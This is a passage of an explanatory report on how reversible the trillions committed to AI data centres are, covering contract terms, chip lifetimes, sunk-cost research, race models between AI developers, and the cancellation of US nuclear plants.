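# Whether AI investment can be reversed once the money is committed, and what follows for governance

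## What has been committed to AI, and how firmly

Artificial intelligence models such as ChatGPT run in data centres, large buildings that hold many thousands of specialised chips and the power supply and cooling they need. Developers use the chips to train a model, by adjusting it on huge quantities of data, and then to run it for users. Demand for both has grown fast since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Most of the money for new capacity comes from five hyperscalers, companies that run very large data centres for their own use or to rent out: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (the owner of Google), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Oracle.

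By October 2026 these five had promised more than $3 trillion of future spending. That same year, voters, legislators and some heads of AI companies called for a slowdown in the build-out or in the development of the models it serves. Whether anyone can still slow, redirect or stop the build-out depends partly on how much of the promised spending is binding, as a signed lease is, and how much is only a forecast to shareholders.

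### Sunk, committed and planned money

Sunk cost is money a company has already spent and cannot recover. Committed spending is money it has not yet paid but owes under a signed contract, such as a lease or a purchase order. Planned spending is money it has announced or forecast but does not owe to anyone, so it can cut the amount without penalty. Most headlines concern capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Capex can fall into any of these categories, since last year's is already spent and next year's is partly under contract and partly only planned. Adding the $3 trillion to the capex forecasts would therefore double-count much of it, because that part will appear in the forecasts as the bills fall due.

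Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have spent $1.1 trillion on AI over three years, according to TweakTown, which cites the Financial Times. Some of that money could be recovered, since an owner can sell land, a grid connection or used chips. But the most likely buyers of a second-hand AI data centre are the other three companies, so the amount recovered depends on whether they are selling too. If all four tried to sell at once, prices would be low.

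Spending plans have changed considerably, so far upward. In February 2026 the same four companies forecast capex of about $650 billion for the year (Bloomberg, *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies*, 2026). By the end of July the expected figure was $745 billion (Morales, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, 2026). The bank Goldman Sachs puts capex at $405 billion in 2025 and expects it to approach $1.2 trillion in 2027 (SentiSense, *Big Tech's $3 Trillion Hidden AI Commitments Spotlight Investment Surge*). In May, Fortune reported that the rating agency Moody's projected nearly $1 trillion in 2027 for the five hyperscalers plus CoreWeave, a smaller company that rents out AI chips. The two forecasts for 2027 differ by about $200 billion. Some of that gap may come from the dates and the choice of companies, but it still gives some idea of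 how much of next year's spending remains a matter of choice.

### The October 2026 tally

The $3 trillion figure comes from Bloomberg, which added up the commitments in the five companies' filings at the end of October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, divides the total into $1.3 trillion in leases that have not yet begun and $1.9 trillion in other orders, including equipment, buildings and energy. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and Meta for more than $800 billion. A similar count in July found about $2.4 trillion at four companies, excluding Oracle.

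According to 凤凰网's *3万亿美元AI豪赌* (2026), the tally leaves out existing debt and leases already running, and its Microsoft figures date from the end of June. Morgan Stanley estimated that seven technology companies already had $770 billion of such debt and lease obligations on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

However, some of the money has nothing to do with AI. Meta's orders include parts for its consumer hardware, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include content licences. Amazon's leases also cover warehouses, offices, aircraft and vehicles. Some of the money may also be counted twice. Meta buys a lot of computing capacity from cloud companies, and when the seller is another of the five, the same building could enter the total as both Meta's order and the seller's lease.

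Other analysts have reached similar totals using different methods. The Wall Street Journal found about $3 trillion of commitments at nine companies in August, against roughly $600 billion of capex over the previous year, as 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026) reports. That is about five years of spending at the current rate. The nine include chip makers such as Nvidia, which order parts largely to fill the hyperscalers' orders, so Bloomberg's count probably involves less double-counting.

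The companies also measure their commitments differently. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, compared three filings for 30 September 2026 and warned that the figures cannot be meaningfully added together.

| Company | Leases not yet begun | Purchase commitments | What the second figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $130.5 billion | $924.4 billion | Long-term contracts, at the contractual maximum where price or volume can vary, plus open purchase orders |
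| Meta | $355.7 billion | $454.5 billion | Non-cancellable contracts, at the minimum where amounts vary |
| Amazon | $164.9 billion | $254.4 billion | Contracts at the minimum where amounts vary, without orders it can generally cancel |

Alphabet's number is thus closer to an upper bound, and the other two are closer to lower bounds. Some of Alphabet's lead must come from this difference, though no one can tell from the filings how much.

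Most of these obligations are also new. Morgan Stanley figures reported by Axios put Alphabet's long-term purchase contracts at $72.5 billion in 2025. Alphabet (2026) reported $707 billion at the end of June, and the total was $802.1 billion by the end of September. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) lists $237.7 billion of non-cancellable contracts in March, and the total had almost doubled six months later. A decision to hold back would have faced far fewer contractual obstacles at the start of 2026 than at the end.

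### How firm the contracts are

Payment on a purchase commitment is due when the supplier delivers, so the buyer keeps its money longer if a chip maker falls behind or a power line is late. How firm the commitment is also depends on the type of contract.

Energy contracts are among the hardest to leave. Alphabet's run for up to 26 years and generally include substantial termination fees and take-or-pay clauses, which require the buyer to pay for a minimum quantity of electricity even if it uses less. One of Meta's purchase agreements required it to set aside $5 billion in cash, which it cannot use until it has met its obligations. Other commitments are looser. Meta has renewable energy contracts with no minimum volume, and an obligation to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that shrinks if the provider finds other customers. Such resale clauses work well when one buyer leaves a busy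 market but would give little relief if demand fell everywhere.

When payments fall due matters as much as the terms of the contracts. Of Alphabet's $924.4 billion in commitments, $213.4 billion is due within twelve months. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was $51.4 billion, or about $206 billion a year at that pace. Alphabet therefore appears to have committed to roughly a full year of spending at the present rate, although the comparison is inexact because the commitments include some energy and content. It expects to make the significant majority of payments under its supply agreements by 2031. Amazon's contracts for property and equipment fall due sooner, with about half of their $159.6 billion payable by the end of 2027.

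Leases last longer, up to 30 years for Meta and generally 15 to 19 for Oracle. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) describes the risk that capacity will be "difficult to shed" if demand disappoints. Oracle faces this risk most directly because it signs long leases and then rents the computing power to customers on contracts that may end earlier. A tenant cannot sell the building, but it can look for a subtenant, pay the landlord to end the lease, or keep paying rent on empty halls.

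Some newer leases are much harder to leave than they look. According to *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (Moody's, 2026), AI has pushed companies towards shorter terms with options to renew, because they do not want to promise twenty years of rent on a building whose chips will be obsolete in five. Landlords and their lenders accept shorter terms only with some other assurance, often a residual value guarantee. Under this guarantee, if the tenant leaves and the building is then worth less than an agreed sum, the tenant must pay the difference.

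A joint venture owned mostly by funds of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital raised about $27 billion in bonds to build Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Meta will rent the campus from 2029 for an initial four years, for about $12.3 billion, and can extend the lease to 20 years in total. It has also guaranteed the campus's value, starting at about $28 billion and declining over time. To use invented numbers, if Meta left after four years, when the guaranteed value was $25 billion and the campus would fetch $10 billion, it would owe the $15 billion difference on top of the rent it had paid. Meta considers this unlikely and records no liability for it, and a tally of future lease payments includes only the $12.3 billion. The guarantee would cost Meta the most if many companies wanted to leave AI data centres at the same time, because the buildings would then be worth the least.

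Axios notes that any of these contracts could in principle be renegotiated. But chip suppliers and data-centre developers have already borrowed against them, sometimes before the hyperscaler has paid anything. Easier terms for a large buyer would therefore come at the expense of its suppliers' creditors. Bryant (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, warns that the equipment orders could make it harder for the companies that placed them to respond if demand slows.

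### Commitments that companies have already cut

Companies have pulled back before, and Microsoft is the best-known case. In early 2025 analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that it had dropped leases with at least two data-centre operators and abandoned projects in the United States and Europe that would have used about two gigawatts of power, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. The analysts also said that Google and Meta took up some of the capacity. Microsoft's retreat therefore did little to shrink the build-out as a whole. It was also temporary. By August 2026 Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had yet to begin, according to Reuters, second only to Meta among the five companies.

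OpenAI's targets for spending on computing have fallen and then risen. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 the company gave investors a figure of about $600 billion, which it raised to $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). In December Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* put its computing commitments at $750 billion through 2030. These figures cover different periods and probably mix contracts with intentions, so the apparent halving in February overstates what OpenAI gave up.

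Some of the financing planned for OpenAI has been scaled back. Nvidia had proposed to guarantee as much as $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio, but in August it reduced the initial sum to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). In October, OpenAI lowered the target of a funding round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors cut their commitments during a fall in AI shares (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*).

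Apart from some of Microsoft's leases, these were all targets or proposals. They are weak evidence about what would happen if a hyperscaler tried to get out of several hundred billion dollars of signed orders, which none of the five has yet attempted.

### Why chips differ from buildings

A data-centre building can last for decades, but Moody's gives the main equipment inside it a useful life of four to six years. Servers and network equipment account for about 60% of the value of Alphabet's technical infrastructure, and land and buildings for most of the rest. By value, more than half of what a hyperscaler like Alphabet has built will therefore wear out or become outdated within a few years, and the company will have to replace it to maintain its capacity.

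Companies and investors disagree about how many years AI servers last, because the answer affects reported profits. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years a company expects to use it, a charge known as depreciation. Servers that cost $60 billion reduce profit by $10 billion a year if they last six years and by $20 billion if they last three. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that AI chips stay useful for only two to three years, and that the big buyers would understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years, and that this matches how long they run them. The buyers also disagree with each other. In early 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five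 and a half.

The physical side of the investment matters more to reversal than the accounts do. Suppose a company's chips each last five years and it stops buying. If it had bought the same number every year, a fifth of its fleet would retire each year. If it had instead doubled its order every year, buying 10, 20, 40, 80 and then 160 thousand chips, nearly all of the fleet would be young, so the decline would start slowly.

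| Years after the last purchase | Fleet left, steady buyer | Fleet left, buyer that doubled every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 80% | 97% |
| 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 77% |
| 4 | 20% | 52% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% |

The current build-out resembles the right-hand column, since capex is close to doubling between 2025 and 2026. If all chip purchases stopped, more than three-quarters of capacity would still be running three years later. The share of computing power still running would be even higher, because the newest chips are the fastest. Real fleets would also shrink more slowly than the table shows, because owners can keep old chips running as long as the revenue from them exceeds the cost of their electricity.

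To keep its 310 thousand chips, the doubling company must replace 10 thousand in the first year after its boom and 160 thousand in the fifth, repeating all its earlier purchases just to maintain its capacity. In this sense, AI capacity is unusually reversible for an industrial asset. If companies stopped replacing chips, it would be gone in about five years without any government having to demolish anything. But they cannot easily stop now. Alphabet's supply agreements run through 2032, long enough to replace most of its present fleet once under contracts it has already signed.

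### Debt, and AI's share of the American economy

For years the largest technology companies paid for their data centres out of profits, but they now borrow as well. Alphabet and Meta have negative free cash flow (their operations bring in less cash than they spend on capital assets), and Oracle does not expect its own to be positive again until 2028. Fortune estimates that the hyperscalers borrowed about $240 billion for the build-out between September 2025 and May 2026.

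The face value of Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $49 billion to $101 billion in the first half of 2026. Some of its new sterling bonds mature only in 2126, long after today's servers will have been scrapped. Alphabet also raised about $49 billion from ordinary and preferred shares. The new bonds and shares brought in more than its capex for those six months, which was about $81 billion, although it also spent $29.5 billion on the security company Wiz. Oracle is in a weaker position. Its borrowings are about 4.4 times its yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, or 5.7 times when Reuters includes the leases already on its balance sheet.

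Leases that have yet to start are also a debt-like burden, but adding their face value to the debt would overstate that burden. A lease of $1 billion a year for 15 years appears in the tallies as $15 billion. At an interest rate of 5%, those payments are worth about $10.4 billion today.

The AI build-out has also become large relative to the American economy. Four companies expect to spend $745 billion in 2026, which equals about 2.4% of annual US output (a little over $30 trillion) and about a sixth of annual business investment (a little over $4 trillion). These shares are rough upper figures for the four companies, because some of the money goes to sites abroad or to purposes other than AI, and imported chips add nothing to American output. Even so, a government might hesitate to bring investment of this size to a sudden stop.

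### Four meanings of reversal

People who ask whether AI investment can be reversed may have any of four outcomes in mind, and these need to be distinguished because each affects a different part of the money.

1. Slower growth. Companies go on building, but less than they had planned. This touches planned spending first, and the companies could do it tomorrow without breaking a contract, so long as they pay for what they have already ordered.
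2. A halt to new building. No company starts another data centre. This runs into committed spending: the leases not yet begun, the energy contracts and the chips on order. Blocked permits can stop individual sites without stopping the whole.
3. Closure of existing capacity. Owners switch off working data centres, or let the chips in them age without replacement. Here the money is already spent, and what a company loses is the income it expected, together with any rent and guarantees still owing.
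4. A halt to training stronger models. Developers stop producing new frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest level of ability at the time.

The last of these is the least tied to the contracts. A chip that trains models can generally also run them, so a developer could stop training and use its data centres to serve customers with its existing models, without cancelling any leases. But it would lose one of its main reasons for placing the next order, and its investors have paid for capacity partly because they expect better models to sell. A halt to new building would not stop training, since developers could keep training stronger models on their existing chips for as long as the chips lasted.

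## How money already spent and rival spending push a technology forward

Signed contracts can force a company to pay for buildings and chips it no longer wants. But companies also continue projects that no contract obliges them to finish, for reasons that range from mistakes to sound calculation. The difference matters to anyone who wants to slow a technology down, because better advice or a new manager may correct a mistake, while a company that has calculated correctly will change course only if its costs or returns change.

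### When a losing project is worth finishing

Economics textbooks give a simple rule for such decisions: compare the costs and returns that still lie ahead, and ignore sunk costs.

Suppose a company is building a data centre for $10 billion. It has spent $6 billion when demand weakens, and it now expects the finished centre to be worth only $5 billion. Finishing costs another $4 billion and brings in $5 billion, so the company ends up $1 billion better off than if it stops. The project as a whole loses $5 billion, but stopping would lose $6 billion. (This assumes that nobody would pay anything for a half-built data centre. If the company could sell the site for $2 billion, it should stop.)

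Now suppose a new rule adds $1.5 billion to the remaining cost, perhaps by requiring the centre to supply its own power. Finishing then costs $5.5 billion and brings in $5 billion, so the company is better off stopping. The rule costs far less than the $6 billion already spent, but it is enough to stop the project because it exceeds the $1 billion the company would have gained by finishing. That gain grows as the work goes on, because less remains to be spent.

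| Spent so far | Left to spend | Gain from finishing a centre worth $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $8 billion | −$3 billion |
| $4 billion | $6 billion | −$1 billion |
| $6 billion | $4 billion | +$1 billion |
| $8 billion | $2 billion | +$3 billion |

Committed spending works the same way as money already spent. If the company must pay $2 billion of the remaining $4 billion whether or not it finishes, only the other $2 billion counts as a cost of finishing. The rule would then have to add more than $3 billion in costs to stop the project.

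Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, quote a nuclear industry executive who said the trick was to start building plants before the anti-nuclear movement noticed, because by the time it objected there would be "a million tons of steel and concrete in the ground". Arkes and Blumer call this reasoning irrational. It may still be sound as a prediction that owners will finish their plants, since the owner of a half-built plant no longer has to buy the steel and concrete. The prediction fails if the estimated remaining cost rises as fast as the owner spends.

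### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment is the error of putting more money into a failing course of action because of the money already spent on it. Some writers call it the "Concorde fallacy", after the Anglo-French supersonic airliner.

The psychologist Barry Staw ran the classic experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, in 1976. He asked 240 business students to play a company's finance executive. Some chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million of research money, while others took over a choice already made. The students then learned how the chosen division had performed and split another $20 million between the two. Those whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million. Those whose own choice had done well gave it about $9 million, and students who had taken over someone else's choice gave about the same or slightly less. Staw concluded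 that people spend more on a failure when they feel responsible for it. Later replications have been less successful. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one mixed outcome and one failure, and *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

Arkes and Blumer ran ten experiments on whether money already spent affects choices. In one, 61 students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend, and that they expected to enjoy the cheaper one more. Thirty-three chose the $100 trip. When another 181 students were asked the same question, only about a third chose it, and those who had studied economics were no less likely to do so than the rest.

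In another experiment, which used real money, a university theatre's ticket office randomly assigned season ticket buyers to pay the full $15 or get $2 or $7 off. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.11 tickets, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so this is fairly weak evidence for an effect that fades within months.

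One question described an aircraft company whose rival had just launched a better plane. The company had spent most of a $10 million budget on its own plane and needed $1 million more to finish it. Of 48 students, 41 would have finished it. Only 10 of 60 would have spent $1 million to start such a plane from nothing, and in another version only 10 of 60 would have spent $10 million to start one. But neither comparison isolates the effect of the sunk cost, because a student might reasonably pay $1 million to complete a $10 million plane, yet refuse to pay $1 million for a cheap plane or $10 million for a good one.

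Guenzel's *In Too Deep* gives better evidence about companies. When one company buys another with a fixed number of its own shares, a rise in the stock market between signing and completion makes the purchase more expensive for reasons unrelated to the business being bought. Guenzel compared American deals since 1980 and found that buyers who had paid more because of such rises were slower to sell the business later. The rate of sale was 8% to 9% lower at the upper quartile of these cost changes than at the lower quartile. The effect fell by 30% to 50% once the chief executive who had made the deal left, and it was weaker in companies that were short of money.

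This effect is modest. If it also applies to data centres, it would delay some exits but prevent few, and it would weaken as chief executives changed or cash ran short.

### When past spending is a reason to continue

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that reacting to sunk costs is often rational, because past spending carries information, affects reputations, or leaves less money and time for anything else.

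The information argument applies to projects whose total cost nobody knows. An earlier version of the paper, quoted in Gwern's essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, points out that past spending usually indicates how close a project is to success. Past spending is irrelevant only if the chance of succeeding with the next dollar never changes. This information can also be a reason to stop. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely (2011) cite a study of oil exploration in which geologists became less willing to continue a project as the number of dry wells, and therefore the sunk cost, went up.

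AI developers can justify paying for the next generation of models by pointing out that each generation has been stronger than the last. That may be a good argument, but it depends on how much the models have improved, regardless of what the earlier ones cost.

Reputation gives a company a more direct reason to persist. If it abandons projects at the first setback, suppliers will be less willing to build factories for it. The people in charge have reputations too, and Gwern notes that a loss to an organisation is not necessarily a loss to the coalition that runs the project. Managers whose jobs depend on a data centre may keep it going at the shareholders' expense, even if they understand that sunk costs should not affect the decision. Guenzel looked for such career motives in mergers and found little evidence of them, as the effect was no stronger among younger chief executives, who have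 more of their careers ahead of them.

### Why firms stay in at a loss

A company can also be right to keep running a finished plant at a loss. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989), the economist Avinash Dixit worked out when this is the case. In the model, a firm can pay *k* to build a plant that costs *w* a year to run and makes one unit a year, which sells at a price *P*. Closing the plant costs *x*, and the interest rate is *r*. If the price never changed, the firm would build when *P* was above *w + rk*, which covers running costs and interest on the building cost, and close when *P* was below *w − rx*.

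When the price moves up and down at random, waiting becomes valuable. The firm builds only at some higher price *H* and closes only at some lower price *L*:

*L < w − rx < w + rk < H*

To find the two prices, Dixit compares the value of owning a plant with the value of not owning one. If the price has no upward or downward trend, the difference is

*G(P) = (P − w)/r + A·P^(−a) − B·P^b*

The first term is the value of running the plant for ever at the current price, the second is the value of being able to close it later, and the third is the value of being able to build later, which the firm gives up when it builds. The exponents *a* and *b* depend on the interest rate and on how much the price fluctuates. At *H* the difference must equal *k*, at *L* it must equal *−x*, and its slope must be zero at both prices. These four conditions determine *H*, *L*, *A* and *B*.

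In Dixit's main example, a plant costs $4 to build, $1 per unit to run and nothing to close. The interest rate is 2.5% and the price fluctuates by about 10% a year. If the price were constant, the firm would build above $1.10 and close below $1. Because the price fluctuates, the firm waits to build until it reaches $1.47 and waits to close until it falls to 77 cents. At 90 cents the firm loses 10 cents on every unit but is still right to stay open, because if it closed and the price recovered, it would have to pay the $4 again. Between 77 cents and $1.47, the firm keeps an existing plant running but would not build a new one.

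Dixit (1992) observes in *Investment and Hysteresis* that real firms do this, staying in business for long periods while absorbing operating losses. For data centres, termination fees and value guarantees raise the cost of closing, which lowers *L* further. But Dixit assumes a plant that lasts for ever, whereas AI chips wear out, and owners need a higher price to justify replacing them than to keep them running. If the price of computing fell moderately, owners would therefore keep most existing chips running but stop replacing them.

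Research may be easier to stop than production. Weeds (1999), in *Reverse Hysteresis*, modelled a research project with unpredictable results and found that a firm may abandon the project quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while still expecting a profit. If training frontier models is more like research than running a plant, developers might stop training well before they close any data centres.

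### Building to keep rivals out

A company can also benefit from spending it cannot undo. In *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980), Dixit showed how an established company can discourage a newcomer by building capacity first.

Suppose the price of a unit of computing is $120 minus the number of units on sale. A unit of capacity costs $30, running it costs nothing, and a newcomer must also pay $600 to set up. If an established company and a newcomer choose their capacity at the same time, each builds 30 units. The price settles at $60, and the newcomer earns $900 after paying for capacity, or $300 after its set-up cost. But if the established company has already built 45 units, it will run all of them, because each one adds to its revenue at no extra cost. The newcomer's best choice is then to build 22.5 units, which would sell at $52.50 each and earn it about $506 after paying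 for capacity. That does not cover the $600 set-up cost, so the newcomer stays out.

Building capacity deters a newcomer only because the money is sunk. If the established company could resell its capacity at full price, the newcomer could expect it to sell some once they began to compete. A company that builds to deter rivals is acting rationally, and it does not want its spending to be easier to reverse.

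Some AI investment may be meant to deter rivals, although the same construction would make sense if the companies expected high demand. Deterrence also fails against rivals that are already committed. The five hyperscalers have all ordered enormous capacity and can hardly keep one another out, so they may end up with more computing power and lower prices than any of them wanted.

### The race between developers

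In a race, each developer goes faster than it would like because it expects its rivals not to slow down. A game between two firms shows why this can happen even if neither makes a mistake. Each firm chooses either to pace itself or to race. The first number in each cell of the table is what firm A gets, and the second is what firm B gets.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
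| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 3. Verification alone would not help, because a firm certain that its rival is pacing still prefers to race. To deter racing, a penalty would have to be more than 1, or more than 2 if inspectors caught only half the violations.

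If the 4 is changed to a 2, a firm that races alone gets less than it would if both paced. This could happen if customers rejected a rushed product, or if the danger from a hurried model fell largely on its maker. Each firm now wants to pace as long as the other does, so verification is enough. Without it, the firms may still race, because a firm that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. With these numbers, a firm paces only if it thinks its rival is at least 50% likely to pace.

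*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) includes a rule under which a team that skips safety precautions may be caught and then earn nothing from the market. Adding this rule can turn one game into the other. In the original game, if the chance of being caught is above one in four, the lone racer's expected payoff falls below 3, so a team does better to pace when its rival paces.

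Repeating the original game can also encourage pacing. Suppose each firm threatens to race forever if the other races once. Pacing is then worthwhile for a firm that values a payoff next year at least a third as much as the same payoff this year. The firms need verification because they have to notice a violation before they can retaliate. But the threat won't deter a firm if one year of racing wins a permanent lead, as some AI developers fear it might.

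*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams give up. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c − s* builds the first powerful AI, so caution slows a team down. The winner causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*, in which case every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival.

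Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s − d*, so winning is worth at most *s − d* to it. Letting the leader win is worth *(1 − e)s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The second team holds back as long as *s* is no more than *d/e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

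In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to narrow the lead. If capabilities are drawn uniformly at random, going from two teams to five halves the expected gap between the top two. Danger also rises as teams learn about one another's capabilities, because close rivals then know they are close. This differs from what a firm learns through verification, which is whether its rival is keeping to an agreement. Making winning less valuable is one way to reduce the danger. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the model to developers who promise in advance to give away much of any extremely large profit.

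Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three AI developers. Each gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. When they race, they take 18 months to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan set the strength of competition so that the developers would choose that speed, so the model cannot show how fast real companies are racing. It is more informative about restraint by a single company. When one developer slows to the coordinated pace, the others also slow down, but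 by less, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players chose the unsafe option more often when they were trailing, and that they also responded to what their opponent had just done. Players in an experiment have much less at stake than companies do, but the result suggests that a company in third or fourth place could cause an agreement between the leaders to fail.

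### Lock-in and technological momentum

Lock-in occurs when leaving a technology costs more than staying with it, even if another would have been better at the start. The economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives the standard model. Two technologies compete for users who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the users prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose a user's preference is worth 10 and each earlier adopter adds 2. Once B is more than five adopters ahead, every later user chooses B, even those who prefer A. A few chance arrivals at the beginning can therefore settle the outcome, and users may all end up with a technology that serves them worse than the other would have, even though each chose sensibly.

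Railway gauges are a familiar example of lock-in. Jedlička (2026) notes in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and that the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. Economists disagree about how often lock-in preserves an inferior technology. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis examined the best-known case, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that the alternative Dvorak layout was better.

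AI chips are a weak source of lock-in because companies replace them every few years. The energy system around them changes more slowly. *Power Couple?* (Gui and Dai, 2026) describes utilities that run coal and gas plants harder, and postpone closing them, to meet demand from data centres. Those plants could keep running for other customers even if the data centres closed.

A large technical system gathers machines, engineers, managers and habits, and its people look for ways to keep it growing. The historian Thomas Hughes called this technological momentum, an idea he developed in a 1969 essay on German synthetic fuel. During the First World War the chemical company BASF built large high-pressure plants to make ammonia for explosives. After the war it needed new work for its equipment and specialists, so it turned to methanol and then to petrol made from coal. By the early 1930s BASF was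 part of the combine IG Farben, whose synthetic petrol cost far more than petrol from crude oil. In December 1933 the new Nazi government agreed to guarantee the synthetic petrol's price and sales. Hughes argued that momentum had helped draw the company towards the regime. The agreement was a backstop, a public guarantee that covers private investors' losses, and it sustained a technology that would probably have failed in the market.

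Momentum comes partly from sound reasoning and partly from error. An engineer who has spent ten years on a process has good personal reasons to want more of it, and may also overrate it. Hughes thought a strong enough outside force could redirect even a mature system, and gave the example of the 1973 oil shock, which pushed American car makers to change their designs.

### The political weight of those who profit

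Investment gives people a reason to defend it. Jedlička expects that workers at AI companies, their suppliers and the firms that build their infrastructure could form a powerful bloc with a common interest in expansion, and that people who lose their jobs to AI could form an opposing one. This forecast fits an older argument in the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. A county that receives most of its tax revenue from one data centre will lobby hard to keep it, while millions of customers who each pay slightly more for electricity may not bother to oppose it.

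Groups that gain from a project often argue that stopping it would waste the money already spent. In 1981 the US Congress considered whether to stop funding the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a canal project in Mississippi and Alabama. Senator Denton of Alabama said that ending a project that had already cost $1.1 billion would be "an unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". Arkes and Blumer treat the remark as an example of the sunk cost effect, but concede that supporters may have had other motives. Denton's state would gain from the canal, so the argument about waste gave him a respectable way to defend a project he already had reason to want. Explaining the sunk cost fallacy to a politician in that position would not change his vote.

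### Why control tends to come late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the dilemma that these mechanisms create for governments. Governments could change a young technology cheaply, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads.

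The more an owner has already spent on a data centre, the more a rule must add to the remaining cost to stop the project. Suppose a centre costs $10 billion to build and will be worth $12 billion. Before work begins, a rule that adds a little over $2 billion to the cost will stop it. After the owner has spent $6 billion, finishing the centre costs only another $4 billion, so the rule must add more than $8 billion.

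Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised governments to favour technologies with short lead times and low fixed costs, so that they could correct mistakes later. AI investment partly meets that standard. Its chips have short lives, which gives companies and governments repeated chances to reconsider, but its long energy contracts give them far fewer.

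## American nuclear plants cancelled by their owners

A nuclear power station takes about ten years to build and costs billions of dollars, so it is the kind of technology Collingridge expected to be hard to control. Yet American electric utilities almost stopped ordering reactors in the mid-1970s and then abandoned nearly half of the capacity they had ordered. No national law required this. The halt applied only to new building, and the utilities kept running the reactors they had finished.

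### Orders and cancellations

The Energy Information Administration, the US Department of Energy's statistical agency, counted the cancellations year by year in *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983). The study treats a reactor as ordered once a utility has ordered its steam-producing equipment, because from then on the utility owes the supplier money if it withdraws.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Reactors cancelled | Cancelled after construction began |
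|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 131 | 0 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 0 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 | 0 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 0 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 | 0 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| Total | 251 | 100 | 18 |

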